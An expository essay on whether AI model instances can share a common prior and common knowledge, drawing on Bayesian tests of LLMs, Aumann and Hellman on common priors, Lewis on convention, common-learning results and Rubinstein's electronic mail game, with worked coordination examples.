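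The argument works only if the model updates on its context as a Bayesian would. In one sense a language model does this automatically, because it assigns a probability to every possible string of text and conditions that distribution on the opening words when it continues a text. But the distribution is over strings, not facts. "It rained, so the match was off" and "The match was off, so it rained" report the same two facts in a different order, and nothing in the way the model works forces their probabilities to be consistent, as Bayes' rule requires of beliefs about the facts.

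Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one of their examples, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, and the model gives odds for Jane Austen against Shakespeare. The speaker then says, "I prefer reading social observers." By Bayes' rule, the odds should be multiplied by how many times likelier the model finds this remark from someone who has named Austen than from someone who has named Shakespeare. Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the shifts Bayes' rule requires and the actual shifts ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and larger models generally had higher correlations.

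However, every model shifted too little. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 typically multiplied them by about 1.9. This alone does not rule out a common prior, because a model that always discounts evidence may behave like a Bayesian who distrusts her sources. The scatter in the shifts is harder to explain this way. All the models were fairly small and had no post-training. Imran and colleagues also warn that the probability a model assigns to a phrase may be a poor guide to the beliefs it acts on.

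Another test uses the fact that Bayesians cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to bring you to 80% on average, you should be at 80% today. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that leading models of the time met this condition over short sequences of data but drifted over longer ones. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures departures from the condition by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts how the belief then changes. A positive score means the model tends to become surer of whatever it already believed.

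### Do the probabilities fit together?

Newer models pass simple tests of coherence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite almost always added up to 1. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models gave a higher probability to two things together than to one of them alone, a common human mistake. In English, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did. But when the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity increases, the same three models got the order wrong in 29% to 33% of comparisons.

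*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the most relevant test, because it requires models to infer something from the records in their contexts. Suppose a model reads a source's past reports and must estimate the probability that the source's new claim is true. It might assign a 70% probability to the source being careful, a 90% probability to the claim being true if so, and 50% if not. By the law of total probability, it should then assign the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one to fit the others.

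The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to the answers assembled from their parts, differing by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies that persisted when the question was reworded. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on simple problems whose records stated every number. The large gaps mostly appeared when the records used words such as "usually", and especially when the claim combined several smaller claims.

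Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than the assembled ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Two models that err in opposite directions could read the same records and reach different probabilities because they reason differently.

Even a single model's answers can depend on how a question is worded. Opus 5.5 had no detectable inconsistency when Potash averaged over three wordings of each question, but the gap between its direct and assembled answers varied noticeably from one wording to another. Two instances that read the same records may therefore disagree if they get slightly different questions. The case for treating the weights as a common prior is strong for the best models on clearly specified problems. It is weaker for smaller models or vague evidence, which agents will often face in their work.

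### Different models and endless data

For two different models, the argument for a common prior has to rely on the shared data. Perhaps models that start out differently will end up with the same beliefs if they see enough of the same text.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people with different priors who see the same ever-growing stream of data. If the two give probability zero to exactly the same events, a condition called mutual absolute continuity, then both should be certain that their predictions of the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close. This convergence is known as the merging of opinions.

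Suppose two people again watch tosses of a coin that may be fair or double-headed. One starts by giving the double-headed coin a probability of 50%, and the other starts at 10%. After ten heads in a row, they have reached 99.9% and 99.1%, so the original difference hardly matters. Absolute continuity excludes the case where the second person starts at exactly zero. She would stay there however many heads she saw, and would go on giving the next toss an even chance of heads while the first person became almost certain of it.

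Training only loosely matches the conditions of this theorem. Two developers use different selections of text, and adjusting weights to improve predictions is not the same as conditioning a prior. Even if two models were perfect Bayesians with identical data, they might still disagree about what produced the data, because the theorem guarantees agreement only on predictions of the data.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two people can still hold substantially different beliefs after infinitely many observations if they have even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how likely each piece of evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false. Earlier results had assumed that people know these likelihoods.

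A simple example shows how the disagreement can last. Ann and Bob each start at 50% on some claim and then read the same endless series of reports about it, each saying "true" or "false". Both expect the reports to be right about 80% of the time, but neither is certain. In the long run, 60% of the reports say "true". Either the claim is true and the reports are right 60% of the time, or it is false and they are right only 40% of the time. If Ann thought from the start that 60% accuracy was three times as likely as 40%, she ends up at 75%. If Bob thought the reverse, perhaps because he suspects that sources which fall short of 80% are trying to mislead, he ends up at 25%. More reports will not bring them closer together, because they only confirm that 60% say "true".

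Ann and Bob make the same predictions about the next report, as the merging theorem requires, but they still disagree about the claim. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so two models could be equally good at predicting what people write about a question while disagreeing about who is right. An earlier version of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues lists coordination as one situation where such differences affect what people do.

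### A prior over each other

For results about games, such as those on correlated equilibrium, the prior must cover facts about the world as well as how the other agent behaves, what it has seen and what it believes. Each agent's own tendencies then count as its private information.

In the cat-and-dog game, the clash between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 over what "on" meant might seem to prove that the two models had no common prior, but they could both have started from these probabilities:

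| | GPT-5.2 reads "on" as cat | GPT-5.2 reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro uses "on" for cat | 45% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro uses "on" for dog | 5% | 45% |

Knowing its own convention, each model is 90% confident that the other shares it. The models have a common prior, but their conventions differ, which that prior makes unlikely. If these two models clash in the same way every time, the prior is also badly wrong. The definition allows this because a common prior makes agents' beliefs consistent with each other, but not necessarily accurate.

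A same-model pair at least starts with the same probabilities for how a copy will behave. These probabilities may be inaccurate, because people wrote most of the pretraining text before the model existed, so it describes how humans and older systems behave. A cross-model pair lacks even this shared starting point.

### Why should anyone share a prior?

Some theorists doubt that rational agents must share a prior. In the standard theory of choice, developed by Leonard Savage, an observer infers both a person's utilities and her probabilities from her choices. Economists accept that one person likes coffee and another likes tea without asking what information explains the difference. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they don't treat differences in probabilities the same way. He also points out that people with a common prior could not openly disagree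 after pooling their opinions, but people openly disagree all the time.

Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998. A prior is supposed to describe what someone believes before she has any information, even about who she is and what she will do. No real person has ever been in that position, so people's choices can't reveal such beliefs. Gul therefore doubted that the common prior assumption had a clear meaning in Aumann's work on correlated equilibrium. Aumann replied the same year that the assumption doesn't have to refer to an earlier stage, because one can state it as a condition on people's current beliefs.

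Gul's objection is weaker for two instances of the same model, because there is a stage before the private information arrives. Anyone with access to the model can start a fresh conversation and ask it for its probabilities. Morris's first objection is stronger for models from different developers, which may simply weigh evidence differently, as people have different tastes.

Hanson's *Why Common Priors* (2001) gives a reason to take such differences more seriously. It argues that if two Bayesians both believe the process that produced their priors could just as easily have given each of them the other's, then their priors must be the same. Training begins from random weights and uses a partly arbitrary data order, so a model that assigns an event 70%, and learns that another random start would have led it to assign 60%, has little reason to regard its own number as better. However, training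 does not require models to draw this conclusion, and they may not.

### Testing for a common prior with a bet

Stephen Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg found a way to state the condition on present beliefs in Aumann's reply in terms of bets. According to *Almost common priors* (Hellman, 2013), agents in a situation with finitely many possibilities have a common prior exactly when there is no bet from which every agent expects to gain, no matter what each has learned.

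Suppose two models have the same information about an event, and it is common knowledge between them that the first assigns it a probability of 0.70 and the second assigns it 0.60. A ticket pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The first model buys the ticket from the second for 0.65. The first expects to gain 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05, and the second expects to gain 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. Since both expect to gain, they have no common prior.

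Such a bet rules out a common prior. If there were one, each agent's expected gain, averaged over everything it might learn, would equal its expected gain under that prior. One agent's winnings are the other's losses, so the two averages would add up to zero and could not both be positive. The converse is harder to prove. Each agent's current beliefs are compatible with a set of priors that it might have started from. If the two sets have no prior in common, a flat surface can separate them, and its slope gives the stakes of a bet that both agents would accept.

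Two instances of the same model can fail this test too. Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 0.70 when the question has one wording and 0.60 when it has another. Each instance is equally likely to get either wording, independently of the other, and neither treats any wording as evidence about the event. They could agree to a bet that takes place only if their wordings differ, in which case the instance with the first wording buys the ticket from the other for 0.65. Whichever wording an instance gets, the bet has a 50% chance of taking place and an expected gain of 0.05 if it does, by that instance's own probability. Both instances therefore always expect to gain 0.025, so they have no common prior even though their weights are identical.

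The test doesn't depend on where the beliefs came from. Hellman gives an example in which two people start with different priors, receive different information, and end up with beliefs that could have come from a common prior, so for betting and agreement they count as having one.

The gauge that reads 1 to 4 is a simpler example of the same point. Suppose Ann and Bob have the displays from its first version. When Ann sees "low", she thinks 1 and 2 are equally likely, and when she sees "high", she thinks 3 is three times as likely as 4. When Bob sees "middle", he thinks 2 is twice as likely as 3. A common prior of 6/16, 6/16, 3/16 and 1/16 for the four readings fits all these beliefs. If they assigned other positive probabilities, a different common prior would fit, because each belief only fixes the ratio between one reading and the next. With these displays, Ann and Bob must therefore have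 a common prior, however they formed their beliefs.

It is hard for outsiders to apply the test by questioning the agents. As long as two agents rule out the same possibilities, one can always construct a case with a common prior that matches their beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any finite depth. The numbers 0.70 and 0.60 are informative only because the two models have the same information and both can rely on that. This is far easier to arrange for AI systems than for people, because an experimenter can write both models' contexts.

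The result also has a technical limit. *Countable spaces and common priors* (Hellman, 2014) shows that with infinitely many possibilities, the absence of a bet does not always determine whether a common prior exists.

### Almost a common prior

Few pairs of models will give exactly the same probabilities, so a yes-or-no test for a common prior is of limited use. Hellman instead defines the prior distance, which measures how far agents are from having a common prior.

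Each agent's current beliefs are compatible with a set of priors. The prior distance between two agents is the distance between the closest pair of priors, one from each set. This distance is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that the two priors give to each possibility. In the example, the first model's probabilities for the event and its opposite are 0.70 and 0.30, and the second's are 0.60 and 0.40. Both differences are 0.1, so the prior distance is 0.1. The prior distance is zero exactly when there is a common prior.

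Hellman proves that if the prior distance is δ and two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities differ by at most δ. When δ = 0, this is Aumann's agreement theorem. Likewise, if neither agent can win or lose more than 1 on a bet, they can't both always expect to gain more than δ from it. Hellman points out that if the distance is below one in a billion, two people might have to risk billions of dollars for each to expect a gain of more than a few pennies.

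More information can only reduce the prior distance or leave it unchanged. If Ann and Bob could not see the gauge at all and started with different probabilities, they would have no common prior. With the displays described above, the distance falls to zero. They may still disagree about the reading, but they can no longer disagree in a way that is common knowledge. A common prior is therefore hardest to get for two models with the same context, because they have no private information that could explain a difference in their probabilities.

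Hellman's bounds apply to agreement and betting, but a small prior distance does not guarantee coordination. Suppose two models play the two-instance game, where the threshold for B is two thirds, and each assigns probability 1 to the other choosing B. If they assign the good state probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, the prior distance is 0.1 and both choose B. At 0.70 and 0.60 the distance is the same, but the second model is below the threshold and chooses A. If the first model still assigns probability 1 to the second choosing B, it chooses B alone and loses 2.

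## When does shared training become common knowledge?

Two models may both have learned that people who have to match a stranger on heads or tails usually choose heads. Before either model can rely on this in a risky joint action, it needs reason to think that the other has learned it too and expects its partner to have learned it. In *Convention*, David Lewis set out conditions that could give people such reasons, and these conditions can be used to test whether shared training gives them to models.

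### Lewis's conditions

Like Aumann's self-evident events, Lewis's conditions replace the infinite list of statements in the definition of common knowledge with something finite. They describe a basis, a single state of affairs that gives people reason to believe every statement on the list. Suppose Ann and Bob are standing together in front of an office door, and a notice on it says that the office closes at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version of Lewis's account that Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden reconstructed in 2003. On this version, the notice is a basis for common knowledge of the closing time if:

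1. Ann and Bob each have reason to believe that the notice is there.
2. The notice gives each of them reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it is there.
3. The notice gives each of them reason to believe that the office closes at noon.
4. Each has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from the notice.

Ann has reason to believe that Bob has seen the notice and that he draws the same conclusions from it as she does. She concludes that the office closes at noon, so she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe this too. Bob can reason the same way about her, and she has reason to believe that he can. She therefore has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe it. Every further level follows by the same reasoning.

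In Lewis's account, these levels are logical consequences of the conditions. They describe what Ann and Bob have reason to believe, whether or not either of them works through the levels. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because the beliefs may be false. For example, a notice with the wrong closing time would still bring Ann and Bob to the door at the same time.

### Is a shared corpus like a notice?

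For two AI instances, the obvious basis for common knowledge is that both learned from text in which people prefer heads. But neither instance saw this happen the way Ann and Bob saw the notice. Training changes a model's weights, and the model usually cannot recall which documents changed them. So it may answer "heads" without any reason to believe that its partner would too.

The corpus also contains text about how developers train models, which supports the claim. For example, Li and colleagues' list of models that learned from Common Crawl is on the web, where later models may learn from it. An instance could reason that language models learn from the web, that web text shows people choosing heads, and that another language model has probably picked this up. It could also reason that its partner has learned from the same accounts of training and can reason about the instance in the same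 way. For something as widespread as the preference for heads, this comes close to meeting all of Lewis's conditions.

However, this reasoning assumes that the partner is a language model. An instance cannot determine from its weights whether this is true, and the partner might be a person or a simple pricing script.

Two instances may know that they are both language models but still have different training cutoffs. Suppose one model's training data ends in 2024 and another's in 2026, and a file-naming convention became popular in 2025. The newer model knows the convention and may also know that the older model's data ends too early to include it. The older model has learned nothing about the newer one, so it can only assume that later models resemble earlier ones.

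Post-training can change the conclusions a model draws from the same text. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle had the same pretraining, but further training had given them opposite rules. Neither copy could have learned the other's rule from web text. A single line of private context can have the same effect. If a shop owner tells her agent to avoid the most obvious option, it will no longer choose heads, and its partner cannot know this, even if the two have identical weights and both know it.

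A text that both agents can see may not work like a notice if they interpret it differently. Crescenzi (2022), in *Coordination through ambiguous language*, imagines a central banker who announces that interest rates will stay the same if growth is "sustained". One firm may think 2% growth is enough, while another thinks it takes 3%. Neither knows the other's threshold, so the public speech works like a private signal to each firm.

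Crescenzi considers players who agree on a plan that depends on such a signal, where each player does best by following the plan. If the language is unambiguous, the result is always a correlated equilibrium. If it is ambiguous, the result is a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which the players may assign different probabilities to the same outcome. Two instances of the same model are probably less exposed to this problem than two firms, because their identical weights make them likely to interpret a phrase the same way.

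A much better basis for common knowledge would be a message in both contexts, such as "You are playing with another instance of the same model, and it has received this message too." An instance that reads and trusts this message has reason to believe that the other has read it. Only the message makes their knowledge public, though shared training helps both instances draw the same conclusions from it.

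Telling people what they already know can change what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old puzzle about diners who may have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except her own, and she will wipe hers only if she is sure that it is messy. Suppose two of them are messy. Everyone can see at least one messy face, but neither messy diner can be sure that the other sees one, and nobody wipes her face. Then the cook announces that at least one diner is messy and starts ringing a bell at intervals. Nobody wipes her face at the first ring. Each messy diner now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped hers at the first ring, so they both wipe their faces at the second.

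### A convention that two instances probably share

Without such a message, an instance may still be fairly confident that its partner shares a convention. In the two-instance game, suppose the state is certainly good and the convention is to choose B in good states. An instance without the convention chooses A. An instance with it chooses B only if B has a higher expected payoff than A. The table gives three possible sets of probabilities and the result for each if an instance with the convention expects its partner to follow it too.

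| | High overlap | Medium overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the convention | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Only the first has it | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Only the second has it | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Neither has it | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the partner has it, for an instance that has it | 0.957 | 0.714 | 0.615 |
| Expected payoff from B for that instance | 0.87 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

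In the high-overlap case, each instance has the convention with probability 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94. An instance that has it therefore assigns probability 0.90/0.94 ≈ 0.957 to its partner having it too. This holds for both instances, so the event "both have the convention" is 0.957-evident.

This confidence stays at 0.957 at every higher order. An instance is 0.957 confident that both have the convention exactly when it has the convention itself, so both instances are this confident in exactly the cases where both have the convention. An instance that has the convention is therefore also 0.957 confident that both are this confident, and the same reasoning applies at each further order. If the levels were independent, each would multiply the confidence by 0.957 again, and it would fall below two thirds by the tenth.

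In the medium-overlap case, the probability is 0.50/0.70 = 0.714, just above the two-thirds threshold, so following the convention is still worthwhile. In the low-overlap case, it is 0.40/0.65 = 0.615, which is below the threshold. Both instances then do better to choose A, even though there is a 40% chance that both have the convention.

A convention can work even if it is rare. Suppose one model in ten picks up an odd habit during training, and instances of the same model nearly always share it. For two instances of the same model, the probabilities might be 0.09 that both have the habit, 0.01 that only the first does, 0.01 that only the second does, and 0.89 that neither does. An instance with the habit would then assign a probability of 0.09/0.10 = 0.90 to its partner having it too, compared with only about 0.10 if it took its partner for an unrelated model. Information that its partner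 is a copy is therefore most useful to an instance when the habit is rare.

All these calculations make the strong assumption that the probabilities are themselves common knowledge, meaning that both instances use the same figures, know that they both use them, and so on. Suppose the first instance has the convention and uses the high-overlap figures, but thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner uses the low-overlap ones. A partner with the low-overlap figures would choose A even if it had the convention. The first instance therefore puts the probability that its partner will choose B at only 0.957 × 0.6 = 0.57, so it should choose A itself, although it is almost sure that its partner has the convention. Any doubt above about 30% would have this effect. If the partner suspects that the first instance has such doubts, it also has reason to choose A.

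A developer could remove much of the doubt by measuring how often a model's instances follow the convention and putting the figures in both instances' contexts. Otherwise each instance has to estimate them. Two instances of one model have the same weights, but they may still reach different estimates if the question is worded differently for each, as the betting test for a common prior showed.

### Learning the same fact from different data

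Facts about the world are a more promising case, because a model may have a lot of evidence for them. The economics paper *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2008) studies whether two agents who learn the same fact from separate evidence end up with common knowledge of it. Each agent receives an endless series of private signals about something unknown, such as whether a coin is biased. The signals are independent from one day to the next, though the two agents' signals on the same day may be related. If each agent would eventually learn the truth alone, and each signal has only finitely many possible values, then the truth becomes approximate common knowledge, meaning that for any *p* below 1, it is eventually very likely to be common *p*-belief.

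The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) note that this is easy to see in two extreme cases. If the signals are public, both agents always have the same evidence. If the signals are independent once the truth is fixed, each agent can learn about the other's signals only by learning about the truth, but that is enough for approximate common knowledge.

In a preliminary version of the paper, Cripps and colleagues (2006) prove the result for independent signals using a *p*-evident event. Suppose Ann and Bob each give the truth a probability of at least 0.95, after enough signals that any agent is at least 95% likely to have become this confident. Ann then gives a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, that her belief is true and that Bob is also at least 95% confident of it. The same holds for Bob. The event "the belief is true and both are at least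 95% confident of it" is therefore 0.90-evident, and the figure approaches 1 with more signals.

When the signals are related, an agent who has seen unusual evidence may suspect that the other has too. The general proof shows that these suspicions shrink with each further level of beliefs about beliefs. *Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps 2024) gives an example in which each agent sees a 0 or a 1 every day, normally in equal numbers, and the two see the same digit three days out of four. Suppose Ann has seen a 0 on 60% of days. She expects Bob to have seen a 0 on 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of days, and she expects him to think that she has seen a 0 on 52.5%. Each estimate is closer to the normal 50% than the one before, so if her own evidence is normal enough to convince her, she can also be confident about Bob's beliefs, his beliefs about hers, and so on.

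The theorem's conclusion can fail if the signals have infinitely many possible values, as Cripps and colleagues (2008) show, or if each signal depends on earlier ones. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of the second case with a noisy clock. At first, both agents see only a meaningless "a" every day. Then one of them stops seeing it, and the other stops a day later. From then on, they get signals that eventually reveal the truth to both.

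But neither agent knows who stopped seeing a's first. If Ann saw ten a's, Bob may have seen eleven, and he would then think that Ann may have seen twelve. This reasoning continues until it reaches an agent who is still seeing only a's and has learned nothing, much like the chain of messages in the electronic mail game. Both agents know the truth, but it never becomes approximate common knowledge. Common learning becomes possible if a public signal repeatedly reveals the state of the clock.

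Cripps (2024) studies agents whose evidence cannot settle every question. Suppose there are four possible states. Ann's evidence never distinguishes state 1 from state 2, and Bob's never distinguishes state 1 from state 3. If the true state is 2, both of them eventually rule out state 3. But Ann still thinks the state may be 1, in which case Bob could not rule out 3. However much evidence they get, they commonly learn only that the state is not 4. Two models could be in this position if their training texts leave different questions open.

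More overlap between the agents' evidence does not always help either. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies a network of agents who each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The payoffs have the same form as in the two-instance game, except that the risky action succeeds only if all of an agent's neighbours choose it too. Before choosing, each agent sees the signals of everyone within a certain distance.

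Suppose agents stand on an endless line and each can see 1,000 places in both directions. Each agent sees 2,001 signals and shares 2,000 of them with its neighbour. Yet if the risky action requires enough confidence, nobody takes it in any equilibrium, however far the agents can see. On a two-dimensional grid, neighbours have many more unshared signals, and coordination becomes possible once the agents can see far enough.

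The results differ because an agent can predict the average of many unshared signals better than it can predict a single one. On the line, an agent with barely enough evidence must worry that the one signal it cannot see will deter its neighbour, and this worry spreads from neighbour to neighbour. On the grid, an agent can predict fairly well what its neighbour's extra signals show overall. Two isolated models do not form an endless line, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it does mean that heavily overlapping data is not enough in general for common knowledge.

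Pretraining also differs from all these theoretical settings. The agents in them have a common prior and know how each other's signals arise, whereas a language model lacks information about how another developer chose its training text. Web pages include copies of and replies to other pages, so they are not independent signals. The results also describe what happens as evidence keeps arriving, but a model's training text stops at its cutoff. These differences hardly matter for a fact as widely known as the capital of France. They matter more for obscure facts, where an instance has to estimate whether the other model's training text contained enough evidence.

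### Do models notice what they share?

In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested whether models notice that another player has the same information. They used a four-player game based on the board game *Dixit*, in which one player, the storyteller, chooses a picture and gives a clue to it. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of the other players identify the picture. It therefore helps if one other player knows the same stories as the storyteller, who can then allude to them. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a picture of a turkey and alluded to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner.

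In the most relevant test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories in their contexts, which their opponents lacked. In some games, Ahuja and colleagues told the two models that they shared the stories. In others, the models had to infer this from their memory of the previous three rounds. The awareness figures come from an analysis of the models' written reasoning.

| | Awareness of the shared stories | Clues that used the stories | Score as storyteller |
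|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told | 0.96 | 0.96 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not told | 0.05 | 0.83 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5, told | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, not told | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

Neither model showed much sign of working out that the other had the same stories. GPT-5 mostly stopped using them, and its score fell by three quarters. Gemini kept using them and did no worse. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the stories influenced Gemini's clues without Gemini realising why this might be useful. Shared information can therefore help two models coordinate even if neither has any belief about what the other knows. But this success is fragile, because if the opponents had known the stories too, everyone might have understood the clues, and a storyteller unaware of who knew what would have had no reason to change them.

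Ahuja and colleagues gave the models the stories in context, so they did not directly test knowledge from pretraining. If anything, I expect shared pretraining to be harder to notice, since a model can reread its context but not its training text.

 Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure, because a model may act on a belief that it never writes down.

In a second game, teammates were always instances of the same model and had the same stories. One teammate had to give a clue to a point on a scale, such as one from "ephemeral" to "permanent", that would bring the other closer to the point than the opponents got. The models managed this only about a third of the time. Most failures happened because the model giving the clue misjudged how its teammate would interpret it, even though the teammate was a copy.

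### Keeping track of who knows what

A model that knows what information its partner has must still predict how the partner will use it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling each of two instances of the same model what the other knew and asking them to choose the same word from a list without communicating. In one scenario, one instance played a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words were "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The sensible choice depends on what the players know about each other.

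| What the players know | Sensible word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows that the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon's profession is the only one that both know |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

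Rocca and colleagues had 14 models play 90 games each, one for every combination of ten scenarios, these three knowledge conditions and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one frontier model in the group, chose the sensible word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

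The other models did much worse. When both players knew each other's professions, most models failed to settle on the sensible word in more than half of their games. When only one player knew, they succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games. Usually, the player who knew more failed to account for its partner knowing less. For example, the tailor would choose "fabric" or "stitches", though the surgeon did not know it was playing with a tailor. When neither player knew, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge, and almost never with the other prompts. Typically, at least one player chose the word that suited its own profession.

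Identical weights do not prevent this last mistake, and may even encourage it. If both instances follow the rule "choose the word that suits your profession", the tailor chooses "fabric" and the surgeon chooses "scalpel". An instance that expects a copy to reason as it does must still account for differences in the copy's context. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word.

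Asking the models to reason step by step tended to reduce matches on words other than the sensible one. It sometimes increased matches on the sensible word, but only the most capable models consistently benefited. Some of the agreement between instances that answer without reasoning may therefore be accidental, and it can disappear when they reason about each other.

The gap between Gemini and the rest is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Most of the other models were small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters, and the study used only ten scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have made the intended word easier for it to find. Rocca and colleagues did not test humans or pairs of different models.

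## Does near-common knowledge survive the electronic mail game?

The tailor and the surgeon had to get only one or two levels of knowledge right. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989), only one of two players learns which situation they are in, and that player can pass this on only through messages that may get lost. The players can get dozens of levels of knowledge right and still have no reason to take a risky joint action.

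### The argument step by step

The payoffs in the two-instance game fit this argument. Choosing B has an expected payoff of 3*q* − 2, where *q* is the probability that the state is good and the other instance also chooses B. Choosing A always gives 0, so B is better only if *q* is above two thirds.

Suppose the state is good with probability 0.4, and only the first instance can see it. If the state is good, the first instance's software sends a message to the second's. Whenever a message arrives, the receiving software automatically sends one back. Each message has a 0.01 probability of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each instance then sees how many messages its own software has sent, and chooses A or B.

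| What happened | Probability | Sent by the first | Sent by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is bad | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The 1st message got lost | 0.004 | 1 | 0 |
| The 2nd message got lost | 0.00396 | 1 | 1 |
| The 3rd message got lost | 0.00392 | 2 | 1 |
| The 4th message got lost | 0.00388 | 2 | 2 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |

If the state is bad, the first instance sees this and chooses A.

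If the second instance has received nothing, either the state is bad, or it is good and the first message got lost. The bad state has a probability of 0.6/0.604, or about 0.993, so the second instance chooses A.

Next, suppose the first instance has sent one message and received no reply. Either its message got lost or the reply did. The probability that its message got lost is 0.004/0.00796 = 1/1.99, or about 0.5025. If it did, the second instance has received nothing and chooses A. The second instance therefore chooses B with probability at most 0.4975, and the first instance's expected payoff from B is at most 3 × 0.4975 − 2 = −0.51. So the first instance chooses A, even though it knows the state is good.

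The second instance is in the same position if it has received one message, replied, and heard nothing more. It assigns a probability of 0.5025 to its reply having been lost. If the reply was lost, the first instance chooses A, as in the previous step, so the second instance chooses A too. The probability is the same at every later step because each event in the table after the first loss is 0.99 times as likely as the one above it. Therefore, neither instance ever chooses B, however many messages arrive.

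In a good state, the software sends 100 messages on average, and at least 20 arrive 82% of the time. When that many arrive, each instance knows that the state is good, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. A more reliable channel does not help either, because if each message gets lost with probability ε, the probability that an unanswered message was itself lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is more than one half however small ε is.

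The argument also works if the two instances know they are copies and each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. A second instance that has received nothing will choose A whatever its copy does, because the state is almost certainly bad. A first instance without a reply therefore can't raise the probability that both choose B above 0.4975 by choosing B. The later steps follow in the same way. To coordinate on B, the copies would have to commit to a rule before they saw their contexts, such as "choose B whenever you know that the state is good". On average this rule would serve them well, since both would choose B in 99% of good states. But a first instance that received no reply would then expect to lose by following it.

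### Why the confirmations do harm

With a single message and no replies, as in the earlier example, the first instance expects silence, so it can still be 99% confident that its message arrived. When it expects a reply, silence means that either its message or the reply was lost, and the two are almost equally likely. In Morris and Shin's terms, a single message can make the good state common 0.99-belief, but with endless confirmations it never becomes even common ½-belief.

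The result also depends on the exchange having no last round, an assumption that Morris and Shin call unrealistic. Suppose the software stops after one message and one reply, and both instances can rely on this. The second instance, having replied, is 99% confident that the reply arrived. In one equilibrium, it chooses B after receiving the message, and the first instance chooses B after receiving the reply. Both then choose B in about 98% of good states (0.99 × 0.99). Each extra confirmation lowers this figure slightly, to about 90% with a limit of ten messages (0.99 to the power of ten), but coordination disappears entirely only if the exchange has no limit.

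A designer could also hide the confirmations. If the first instance sees only that the state is good, and the second sees only whether any message has arrived, they are playing the game with a single message. Network software often works like this, resending lost data and handling acknowledgements without showing them to the program that uses the connection. In this game, an agent that reads a log of every delivery receipt does worse than one that doesn't, even though it has more information.

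Another remedy is to have a third party inform both instances in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) introduces such a mediator and finds that players can coordinate on the risky action if messages get lost rarely enough. In the two-instance game, suppose a mediator sends a separate message to each instance whenever the state is good, and each message gets lost independently with probability 0.01. An instance that receives its message is 99% confident that the other received one too, so B is worth choosing. Both choose B in 98% of good states. An orchestrating program that assigns tasks to several AI agents could be the mediator.

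*Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when the story is made more realistic by changing the timing of messages, or by having groups of more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold if the players can decide whether to communicate.

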